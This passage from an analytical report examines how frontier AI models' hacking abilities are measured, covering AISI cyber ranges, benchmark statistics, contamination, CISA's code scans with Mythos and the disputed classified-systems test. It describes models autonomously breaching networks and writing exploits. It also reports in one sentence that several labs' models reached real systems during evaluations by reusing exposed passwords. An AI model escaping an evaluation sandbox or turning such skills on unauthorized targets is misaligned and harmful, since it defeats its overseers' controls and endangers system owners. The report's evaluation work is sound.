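A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a path to the goal. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model works from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and the harness condenses the record of earlier work when it grows too long.

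Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range. In April it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway. The model was still making progress when the tokens ran out, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve the result.

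The same model could not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, that solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

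AISI concluded from the April runs only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Checking OpenAI's "Critical" claim required a harder range because that claim concerns hardened targets.

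### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI published results from such a range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the designers planted no route to the goal, so the models had to find an unintended one.

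*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network using details from AISI's technical report. The network has three separately administered parts, for the corporate, management and research systems. Its security measures include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine with no login for the company's systems. AISI tells the model only its objective, which is to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account.

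GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; a fault in the test infrastructure cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

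Many headlines instead used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares building a test with passing it, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would take.

AISI's report is candid about what made the test easier than a real attack:

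- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. One was Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets.
- The systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge.

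The last of these matters a good deal because, as Thesis9 reports, AISI thinks the models effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. Zero Energy therefore tested their ability to move through a hardened network much more than their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The missing security team also matters, because a real one would have had fifteen hours to notice the median attack.

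The result is still valuable because a government body tested the hardest kind of claim, on a target the vendor did not choose, and broadly confirmed what the vendor had said. On 1 September OpenAI had gone beyond "cannot rule out" and concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. AISI concluded that its results supported this rating, particularly the part of the definition about new attacks on hardened targets. It reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. However, the test covered only one small network, with no cloud services and no real users.

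AISI kept internet access off throughout, which has become a basic precaution. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### What a handful of runs can show

Ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a small number of runs, the Wilson interval works well. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its limits are:

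[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones", p = 0.3 and n = 10. The midpoint is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356, and the margin on either side is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384 = 0.248. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in the interval from about 11% to 60%.

The later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, giving an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty runs overall. The later checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" three times, which is better evidence that the model had improved, because the first checkpoint never finished it.

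With 12 successes in 12 runs, the upper limit is 100%. The lower limit is the true success rate at which 12 straight successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving p¹² = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.74, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 74%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower limit of 72%, which would have been 62% if AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure. Leaving that run out is fair as long as the model did not cause the fault. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

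More runs would narrow these intervals. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would be 22% to 40%. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Newer models may cost more, but the runs would still cost little compared with five months of work to build a range.

Extra runs can narrow the intervals, but the intervals only describe how often a model would beat the same network again. A model that always beats Zero Energy might fail on a network with a different design, so AISI needs more ranges to learn about networks in general.

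Testers also learn less from repeated attempts at the same task than from the same number of attempts at different tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once. Five attempts at each of eight expert tasks therefore give testers much less information than forty separate tests would.

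### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single ability score. It uses a simple form of item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability A and the task's difficulty D.

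On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If tasks are placed on the same scale, this means:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task. Its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times those odds, or 2.5, which is a chance of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%. On an easier task that the first model solves 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 90, but the chance rises only to 99%. The same 400 points therefore add 51 percentage points on the harder task and 9 on the easier one.

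The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the scale as based on Elo, the chess rating system. CAISI uses the same formula but calculates scores from how models perform on a shared set of tasks, not from matches between them.

A single scale can mislead because a model that is better at one kind of task may not be better at others. In CAISI's own figures, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark (70.5% against 65.6%), though that difference could be chance, and far worse on ExploitBench. A single score would average these results, and an agency worried about exploits would want to see them separately.

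This problem affected the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI in July. The other models' ability scores drew on several benchmarks, but the assessors could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They estimated its overall ability from the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone, which NIST notes made its confidence interval wider. Even the wider interval can't fully account for skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

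Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 did finish "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network with a planted path, once in ten attempts. Such a network is evidently easier to attack than V8, so a model that can't write a browser exploit can still be dangerous to a poorly protected company.

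GLM-5.2 appears in both of CAISI's July publications, so comparing its scores gives a rough test of how repeatable they are. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the 8 July report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. The difference is more than twice the standard error in the first report, so something about the runs or settings probably changed.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and first reproduced the developer's results on two science and mathematics benchmarks to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested the closed American models with their filters switched off but their trained-in refusals still in place, and those refusals may have lowered the models' scores a little.

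CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI reached the same conclusion with its own capture-the-flag tasks, but on its cyber ranges GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. Agreement between two laboratories using different tasks is stronger evidence than a narrow margin of error in either one's results.

### Saturation and contamination

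A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. A saturated test can show that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but not how far the model exceeds that level or which of two strong models is better.

This happened to AISI's capture-the-flag suite in the spring. AISI had been tracking each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It keeps the low limit partly to stop the test from saturating, although this understates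 what the models can do.

The Zero Energy range saturated on first use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November, a shorter period than the range took to design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AI models took less than four months to reach the maximum score on ExploitBench. In May, the best model achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

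A second problem with that score is contamination, which means that the benchmark's tasks or their solutions may have leaked into the model's training data. ExploitBench is exposed to this because its flaws and patches are public. Lee and Brumley also released the benchmark's code and transcripts of the public models' attempts, which lets others check their work but gives later models more material to learn from.

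OpenAI shared the concern and built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

It is tempting to read the missing 61 points as the share that Astra had memorised, but the two versions differ in other ways:

- The new version tests only for arbitrary code execution, and does so in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8. The original gives credit for earlier stages.
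- Some of the new flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution at all, in which case no model could score 100%.
- The limit of 300 turns held some runs back. OpenAI explains that Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of this limit and that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

The 300-turn limit halved one model's score. Lee and Brumley chose it as the fairest measure of effort, but it penalises models that work in many small steps.

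The 39% still shows that Astra can write exploits for some flaws it is unlikely to have seen in training, and far more often than Sol can. But the score doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty. An agency could do that by collecting old and new flaws of the same type, having human exploit writers confirm that each one is exploitable, and grading the model's attempts on all of them in the same way. If the model did much better on the old flaws, memory would be the likely reason. OpenAI chose the new flaws, ran the model and published the scores, so an independent repeat would be useful in any case. V8's patches are public, so an agency could assemble a fresh set every few months.

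Keeping tasks secret is the other defence, and the NSA's classified benchmark relies on it. But secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, since models can become good enough to solve tasks that nobody has leaked.

### Why prepared targets cannot confirm a count

Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws in real software. A score on a prepared target cannot confirm that number, however well the laboratory designs the test.

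Part of the reason is that the testers already know the answer. A capture-the-flag task always contains a weakness, and ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and the patch. Most files in a real program contain no serious flaw, so a useful scanner also has to recognise when there is nothing to report. Wrong guesses at a flag usually carry no penalty and do not appear in the success rate. A model could therefore solve 73% of expert tasks whether it produces one false report for every ten real flaws or ten false reports for every real flaw.

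The number of flaws a vendor finds also depends on things other than the model. A vendor that scans a thousand projects will find more flaws than one that scans ten with the same model, and old, neglected code will yield more than code that people have checked for years. Severity is just as hard to infer from a prepared task, because the task's designer decides in advance how much damage the flaw can do.

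Zero Energy comes closest to a real search, since its designers planted no route. But the models were asked to capture one password hash, not to list every weakness in the network, and AISI had no complete list to check their findings against. Laboratories can plant flaws in real software to estimate what a scan misses, but finding the planted flaws does not show that a vendor's other reports are true.

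Models sometimes find previously unknown vulnerabilities during a test. While working on the rebuilt ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. Both would need the same checks as any other reported flaw before anyone could count them.

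## Scanning government software with the model

Government agencies run much software that no AI company chose and few outsiders have seen. An agency can scan this software with a vendor's model to learn whether the model finds flaws in ordinary working programs as well as in prepared targets. In 2026, CISA began scanning government code with Anthropic's Mythos, and US intelligence agencies tried the model on classified systems. Neither effort has produced published results, and accounts of the classified test conflict.

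### How a code scan works

Developers keep a program's source code in a repository, which also records their changes. Suppose an agency wants to scan the repository of a website where people claim disability benefits.

The scanning team first agrees with the website's owner on which code the model may read, which version, and who may see the results. Recording the exact version lets someone else repeat the scan later. The team also has to deal with code the agency doesn't own, which probably includes open-source libraries and perhaps a contractor's product whose licence forbids the agency from showing the code to another company.

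Next, the team copies the code into an isolated container, so that nothing the model does can reach the live website. Developers sometimes leave passwords or real people's records in a repository, so the team removes these and adds records for made-up claimants. If the vendor hosts the model, the container still needs a connection to send code to the vendor's servers. Old government systems can be hard to run in isolation, since they may depend on a mainframe or another agency's database. If the team can't get the program running, the model can read the code but can't test whether a suspected vulnerability is real.

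The team then sets up the harness. Anthropic's researchers assigned one file to each copy of the model, which works well when the whole flaw is in one file. On a benefits website, one file may handle logins while another displays claims, and the flaw may lie in how the two interact. The team could instead assign each copy one function of the website, such as logging in or uploading a document. It should give every copy a fixed budget and keep the logs of every attempt, including those that found nothing.

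The copies return unconfirmed candidate flaws. A useful report gives the flaw's location in the code, the input an attacker would send, the likely result and a short script that demonstrates the problem. For example, the website might show each claim at a web address ending in the claim number. If the code checks that visitors have logged in but not that the claim is theirs, any claimant can read a stranger's medical details by changing the number. The model's script would log in as one made-up claimant and request another's claim. AddressSanitizer, which Anthropic used to check memory errors, would miss this flaw because the program handles memory correctly.

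Several copies of the model may report the same missing check, so the team merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. The model can often estimate from the code how much damage a flaw allows. But the repository may not show whether the server is open to the internet or only to staff on an internal network, so the team has to ask the website's owner.

Finally, the team sends the owner its reports over a secure channel, since a list of unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker. The owner fixes the code, and the team then reruns each script to check that the attack no longer works.

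If a flaw is in a shared library, the library's maintainers and its other users also need to know. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, partly for this purpose. According to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), it collects reports from many industries, ranks them and coordinates the verification of scans. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool for submitting reports, which looks for duplicates and supports validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

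### How this differs from older kinds of scanning

CISA was scanning other agencies long before it had Mythos, but mostly their networks. An external scanner sends messages to an agency's public-facing machines, works out what software they run and compares it with lists of known flaws. It can find an unpatched server, but it can't find a zero-day in a benefits website, because that flaw isn't on any list.

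CISA also monitors networks from the inside through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2012. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the program's use at 23 civilian agencies. Its recommendations included that the department and CISA address problems with the quality of the program's data.

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a running system. They usually have a goal, such as reaching a particular database, and may ignore any flaw that doesn't help them get there.

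| | What it examines | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External network scan | Machines that anyone can reach over the internet | Known flaws and risky settings | Unknown flaws, and anything behind the firewall |
| Internal monitoring | Devices and software on an agency's network | Unpatched or unauthorised devices and software | Unknown flaws |
| Penetration test | A running system, usually with its defences on | A working route to a goal | Flaws that the testers didn't need |
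| Code scan with a model | Source code, and the program running in isolation where possible | Known and unknown flaws in that code | Mistakes in how staff set up the live system |

News reports sometimes confuse scanning networks with scanning code. In June, Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that officials were considering whether CISA should use Mythos to scan agencies' networks. The work that Reuters reported a month later was scanning code.

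### CISA's authority to scan other agencies

Federal law lets CISA look for flaws in other civilian agencies' systems, even without their permission. The main powers are in section 3553 of Title 44 of the US Code, available on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The law gives them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA:

- Under paragraph (b)(6)(D), the secretary can carry out "targeted operational evaluations", including vulnerability assessments.
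- Under paragraph (b)(7), the secretary can hunt for vulnerabilities in federal information systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies".
- Under paragraph (b)(8), the secretary can provide services to an agency that asks for them, with or without charging for them.

CISA can also issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. A 2019 directive required agencies to stop blocking CISA's external scanner and to fix the critical flaws it found within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Executive Order 14409 called for new directives to speed up the defence of civilian systems, and CISA issued one on 10 June, according to Nextgov/FCW.

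These powers do not cover national security systems, which include classified systems. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, likewise makes the Committee on National Security Systems responsible for national security systems, the Secretary of War for military systems and CISA for civilian ones. CISA therefore had no authority to order the test on classified systems.

CISA's power to hunt for flaws also might not allow it to send another agency's source code to a private company's servers, especially when a contractor owns some of that code. CISA will often need the owner's help too, because it may not have the passwords to the repository or know how to build the program.

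The power to scan without notice is still valuable for testing a model because CISA can pick targets that neither the vendor nor the owning agency chose, and the agency can't clean up the code beforehand.

### What is known about CISA's scans

On 6 July 2026, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CISA was scanning government code repositories with Mythos. One of them said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the work (Satter, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). The team carries out security assessments and hacking exercises across government, so it should have people who can tell whether a reported flaw can be exploited.

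Two of the sources said the audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities about a month after CISA got access to the model, but they gave no details. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned, what kinds of flaws it had found or how severe they were. A CISA representative offered in June to see whether there was anything to share, then stopped answering emails. Anthropic did not respond to questions.

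"A large number" of flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how much code the team scanned. For example, 500 flaws would be one per thousand lines in half a million lines of code, but one per hundred thousand in 50 million lines. It also matters whether the sources counted only flaws that CISA's staff had confirmed or everything the model had reported. A conventional code scanner might also have produced a long list from the same repositories. The report is decent evidence that CISA found the model useful enough to keep running, but very weak evidence for any of Anthropic's specific claims.

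Outside specialists made similar points that week. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) reports that they found it unclear what code the model was scanning and thought the value of the work would depend on how agencies sorted through the results. CISA may struggle with the sorting. It has lost more than a third of its staff and never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, according to Axios.

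CISA does not appear to have published any results since. In its July announcement, the White House said that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities and coordinating checks, but gave no counts or severity ratings. A senior official told The Record that AI had made it possible to discover vulnerabilities on a scale "that we have not seen before", but also gave no figures.

### The test on classified systems

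Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing and that it identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

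The two accounts could both be true. The official did not rule out that the model had exploited the flaws later, or that it had broken into some systems quickly. Warner may have combined two facts, that the model found flaws within hours and that it eventually got into most of the systems. Or Warner may have repeated exactly what Rudd told him, and the official may have been playing down what the model did. Warner's account was at least second-hand, and the official would not be named.

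A finding could become exaggerated as it passes from a testing team to a Senate hearing. For example, the model might report a flaw in a classified database after two hours. The team tells its director that the model found a way in within two hours. The director tells a senator that the model got in within hours. After hearing similar reports about other systems, the senator tells a committee that the model broke into nearly all of them. Each person only shortened what they heard, but nobody checked that the flaw was real, that an exploit for it worked, or that the exploit got past the system's other defences.

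News coverage changed the story further:

- The headline of Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) has the model hacking the systems. The opening of the article reports only that the NSA discovered vulnerabilities in its own systems while testing the model.
- The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a subheading that quoted the NSA chief directly. The words were Warner's account of what Rudd had told him.
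- VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*, which cites The Economist, changed "almost all of our classified systems" to almost all of the systems *tested*, which could be a much smaller number. It also named the model as Mythos 5, whereas the Associated Press's official did not specify a version.

Other outlets were more careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) pointed out that the incident was a red-team exercise (an authorised attempt to break in), not an outside breach. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

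Warner's version could be true. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could get through AISI's hardened test network in a median of about 15 hours, though that was a different company's model, five months later. AISI reported the number of attempts, the model's starting point and which defences it had switched off. But for the classified test, the public doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, whether the model began with source code or a login, whether anyone was defending the systems, or how much people helped the model. Until those details come out, the safest conclusion is the official's, that Mythos found some flaws in sensitive systems within hours.

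IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advises organisations to strengthen segmentation, isolation and detection now while they plan longer-term upgrades. Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. These measures help whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found flaws in them, so defenders can act before they know which happened.

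### How independent these scans were

In Anthropic's own tests, the company chose the targets, supplied the model and ran it. Both government efforts changed some of this.

| | CISA's scans of government code | The test on classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | The government | The government, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Who supplied the model? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
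| Who ran it? | CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team | Intelligence agencies together with Anthropic |
| Who judged the results? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who published? | Nobody officially; anonymous sources spoke to Reuters | Nobody officially; a senator and an anonymous official spoke |

CISA's scans are the more independent of the two. Anthropic presumably had no say in which repositories the team scanned, and many were probably private, so the model is less likely to have been trained on them. The code may also differ from what Anthropic usually tests. Government agencies have many web applications and business systems written in languages such as Java, which prevent most memory-safety flaws. If Mythos found serious flaws in these systems, that would be new evidence that it can find more than the memory-safety flaws Anthropic concentrated on.

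Anthropic's part in the classified test makes the result harder to interpret. The company's staff know how to use their model effectively, so their help could be valuable to an agency defending its own systems. But if they wrote the prompts or steered the model when it got stuck, the result reflects their skill as well as the model's ability. An attacker who stole the model wouldn't have that help. No public account describes what Anthropic's staff did.

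Who judged the results also matters, because CISA and Anthropic hire from the same small pool of experts. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on tracking software flaws, was leaving for a new job. SecurityWeek lists her as Anthropic's head of vulnerability disclosure and security community. No public information connects her with the Mythos scans, and people with her experience are widely in demand. Still, an agency that publishes a judgement of a vendor's model should name the people who made it and disclose any job talks they had with the vendor.

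Both efforts do worst on publication. Anthropic at least released a ledger that outsiders could compare with its totals, while the government has published nothing that outsiders can check.

### Turning a scan into a test

CISA scans code to find flaws and get them fixed. A scan can do that job well without revealing much about the vendor's claims. To make it a real test as well, the agency would have to make several decisions before running the model:

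1. Write the claim down in a form that could turn out to be false. For example: "For the same spending, this model finds at least twice as many high-severity flaws as the best model on general sale."
2. Draw the repositories at random from a list of the government's private code, and record the exact version of each. The vendor should not learn which ones until the scan is over.
3. Decide what counts as a confirmed flaw, who will rate its severity and how much each tool may spend.
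4. Save these decisions in a file and publish its hash before the scan, as the NSA could do for its benchmark.
5. Run other tools on the same code. These should include a conventional code scanner, an older or cheaper model and, if possible, a rival company's best model.
6. Remove the names of the tools and shuffle the reports together before reviewers see them, so that nobody knows which tool produced which report.
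7. Publish a summary of the confirmed flaws by severity for each tool, once the owners have patched them.

The comparison with other tools matters most because the main dispute about Mythos is whether it outperforms them. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks". SecurityWeek reports that many of them regularly used other models for security audits. They were arguing against the export controls on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down how special Mythos was. CISA could help settle the dispute by scanning the same code with several models.

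A published summary might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Tool | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed | High or critical | Medium | Low | High or critical flaws that no other tool found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 400 | 340 | 60 | 150 | 130 | 15 |
| Older public model | 380 | 250 | 42 | 110 | 98 | 3 |
| Conventional scanner | 2,000 | 160 | 14 | 50 | 96 | 2 |

With these results, the claim of "at least twice as many" would fail, because the new model found 60 serious flaws in government software, only 1.4 times the older model's 42. The vendor could still truthfully announce that its model had found 60 serious flaws. The new model would also still be worth using, since it found 15 serious flaws that both other tools missed and made far fewer false reports.

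The summary should also give the number of repositories, the amount of code, the languages and the cost of each scan. If reviewers checked only some of the reports, readers need to know how many they checked and how the agency picked them.

The three tools in the example produced 2,780 reports in total. At an hour per report, five full-time reviewers would need about 14 weeks to check them all. To reduce the work, CISA could have reviewers check only a random sample of each tool's reports, or run the test on fewer repositories.

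The comparison would also compete with CISA's main job of defending the government, which should begin with the most exposed and important systems rather than a random sample. CISA could do both by scanning those systems first and setting aside a small random group of repositories for the comparison. The comparison could also conflict with the work of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse. The executive order asks it to "deconflict" scanning, and the official who spoke to The Record didn't want to waste resources scanning for the same vulnerabilities twice. That is sensible for defence, but a comparison requires several tools to scan the same code, so the clearinghouse would need to make an exception.

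Security is a more serious objection, because using each additional hosted model means sending government code to another company. CISA could limit the comparison to less sensitive repositories, or run open-weight models on its own computers. A published summary should carry less risk, because it can combine results from many agencies and omit system names. It would reveal that government software had contained serious flaws, but foreign intelligence services surely assume that already.

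The intelligence agencies could apply the same approach to classified systems. Before a test, they could write down how many systems the model would attack, what access it would start with, how long it would have and what counted as breaking in. Afterwards, they could publish how many systems it broke into and how long it took, without naming any of them. They should also report how many times vendor staff helped the model.

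## Deciding whether a reported flaw is real

A scan produces reports of suspected flaws, and somebody has to find out which flaws are real. An agency can do this without access to the model. It needs only the report, the program and a skilled reviewer, so it can check a vendor's findings the same way it checks its own.

### Checking one report

Suppose the disability benefits website also lets claimants upload scanned documents as images, which it opens with an open-source library. A model generates a report that a malformed image makes the library write past the end of the memory set aside for that image, and includes the image as evidence.

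The reviewer first tries to reproduce the problem on a clean build, by downloading the version named in the report from its official source, compiling it on a fresh machine and opening the image. A clean build matters because the model may have changed its own copy of the program. Carlini and colleagues, for example, let Mythos Preview add debugging code while it tested its guesses. Reproducing the problem rules out flaws that the model imagined, introduced itself or found in some other version. But some flaws appear only with certain compiler settings, or once in fifty runs, so the report may be true even if the reviewer sees nothing go wrong.

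The reviewer also needs an objective sign of the flaw. For a memory error, the reviewer builds the library with AddressSanitizer and checks that opening the malformed image sets off an alarm and opening an ordinary one does not. This rules out a misreading of the code and leaves little to dispute. Most other flaws set off no alarm. For the missing check that exposed other claimants' details, the reviewer can run the model's script, but someone still has to decide whether the website was meant to allow this. Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose their near-perfect check when they move from memory errors to logic flaws like this one.

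Next, the reviewer checks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. The model may have passed its image directly to the library, while the website converts every upload to another format first. The flaw would be real but harmless to this website, though other users of the library might still be exposed. People can disagree about which inputs an attacker controls and how much to trust the other defences. Reviewers can also dismiss a flaw too quickly. Carlini and colleagues describe a FreeBSD flaw where the source code suggested that a standard defence was likely to block an attack. Only a test showed that the defence did not apply there.

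The reviewer next removes duplicates, because ten crashes in ten places may come from one mistake. The reviewer can fix that mistake and rerun all ten test files. If a crash disappears, it probably had the same cause. The reviewer also checks whether someone else had already fixed the flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Even honest counts can differ, because there is no settled rule for when two flaws are the same. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists one security advisory for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, that covers three separate findings. One of those findings has two CVE numbers, which are identifiers from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of flaws reported to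 maintainers, mainly because many findings were duplicates of others.

The reviewer then scores the flaw's severity and sends the report to the maintainers, who know what the code is meant to do. Their judgement can change the result a great deal, as it did for curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project a report listing five vulnerabilities, which the model had "confirmed" by rereading the source code. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* that he and curl's security team spent several hours on the findings and accepted one, a low-severity flaw. They judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false reports about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

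The maintainers' verdict on a reported flaw isn't always final. They may be too busy to look closely, or may define a vulnerability more narrowly than US law does. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that the legal term covers anything in software that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". An agency should therefore record the reviewer's verdict and the maintainers' verdict separately.

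### Scoring severity

Many organisations score severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The rater answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage it allows, and each answer has a number. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the flawed program, the formula is:

score = 6.42 × damage + 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

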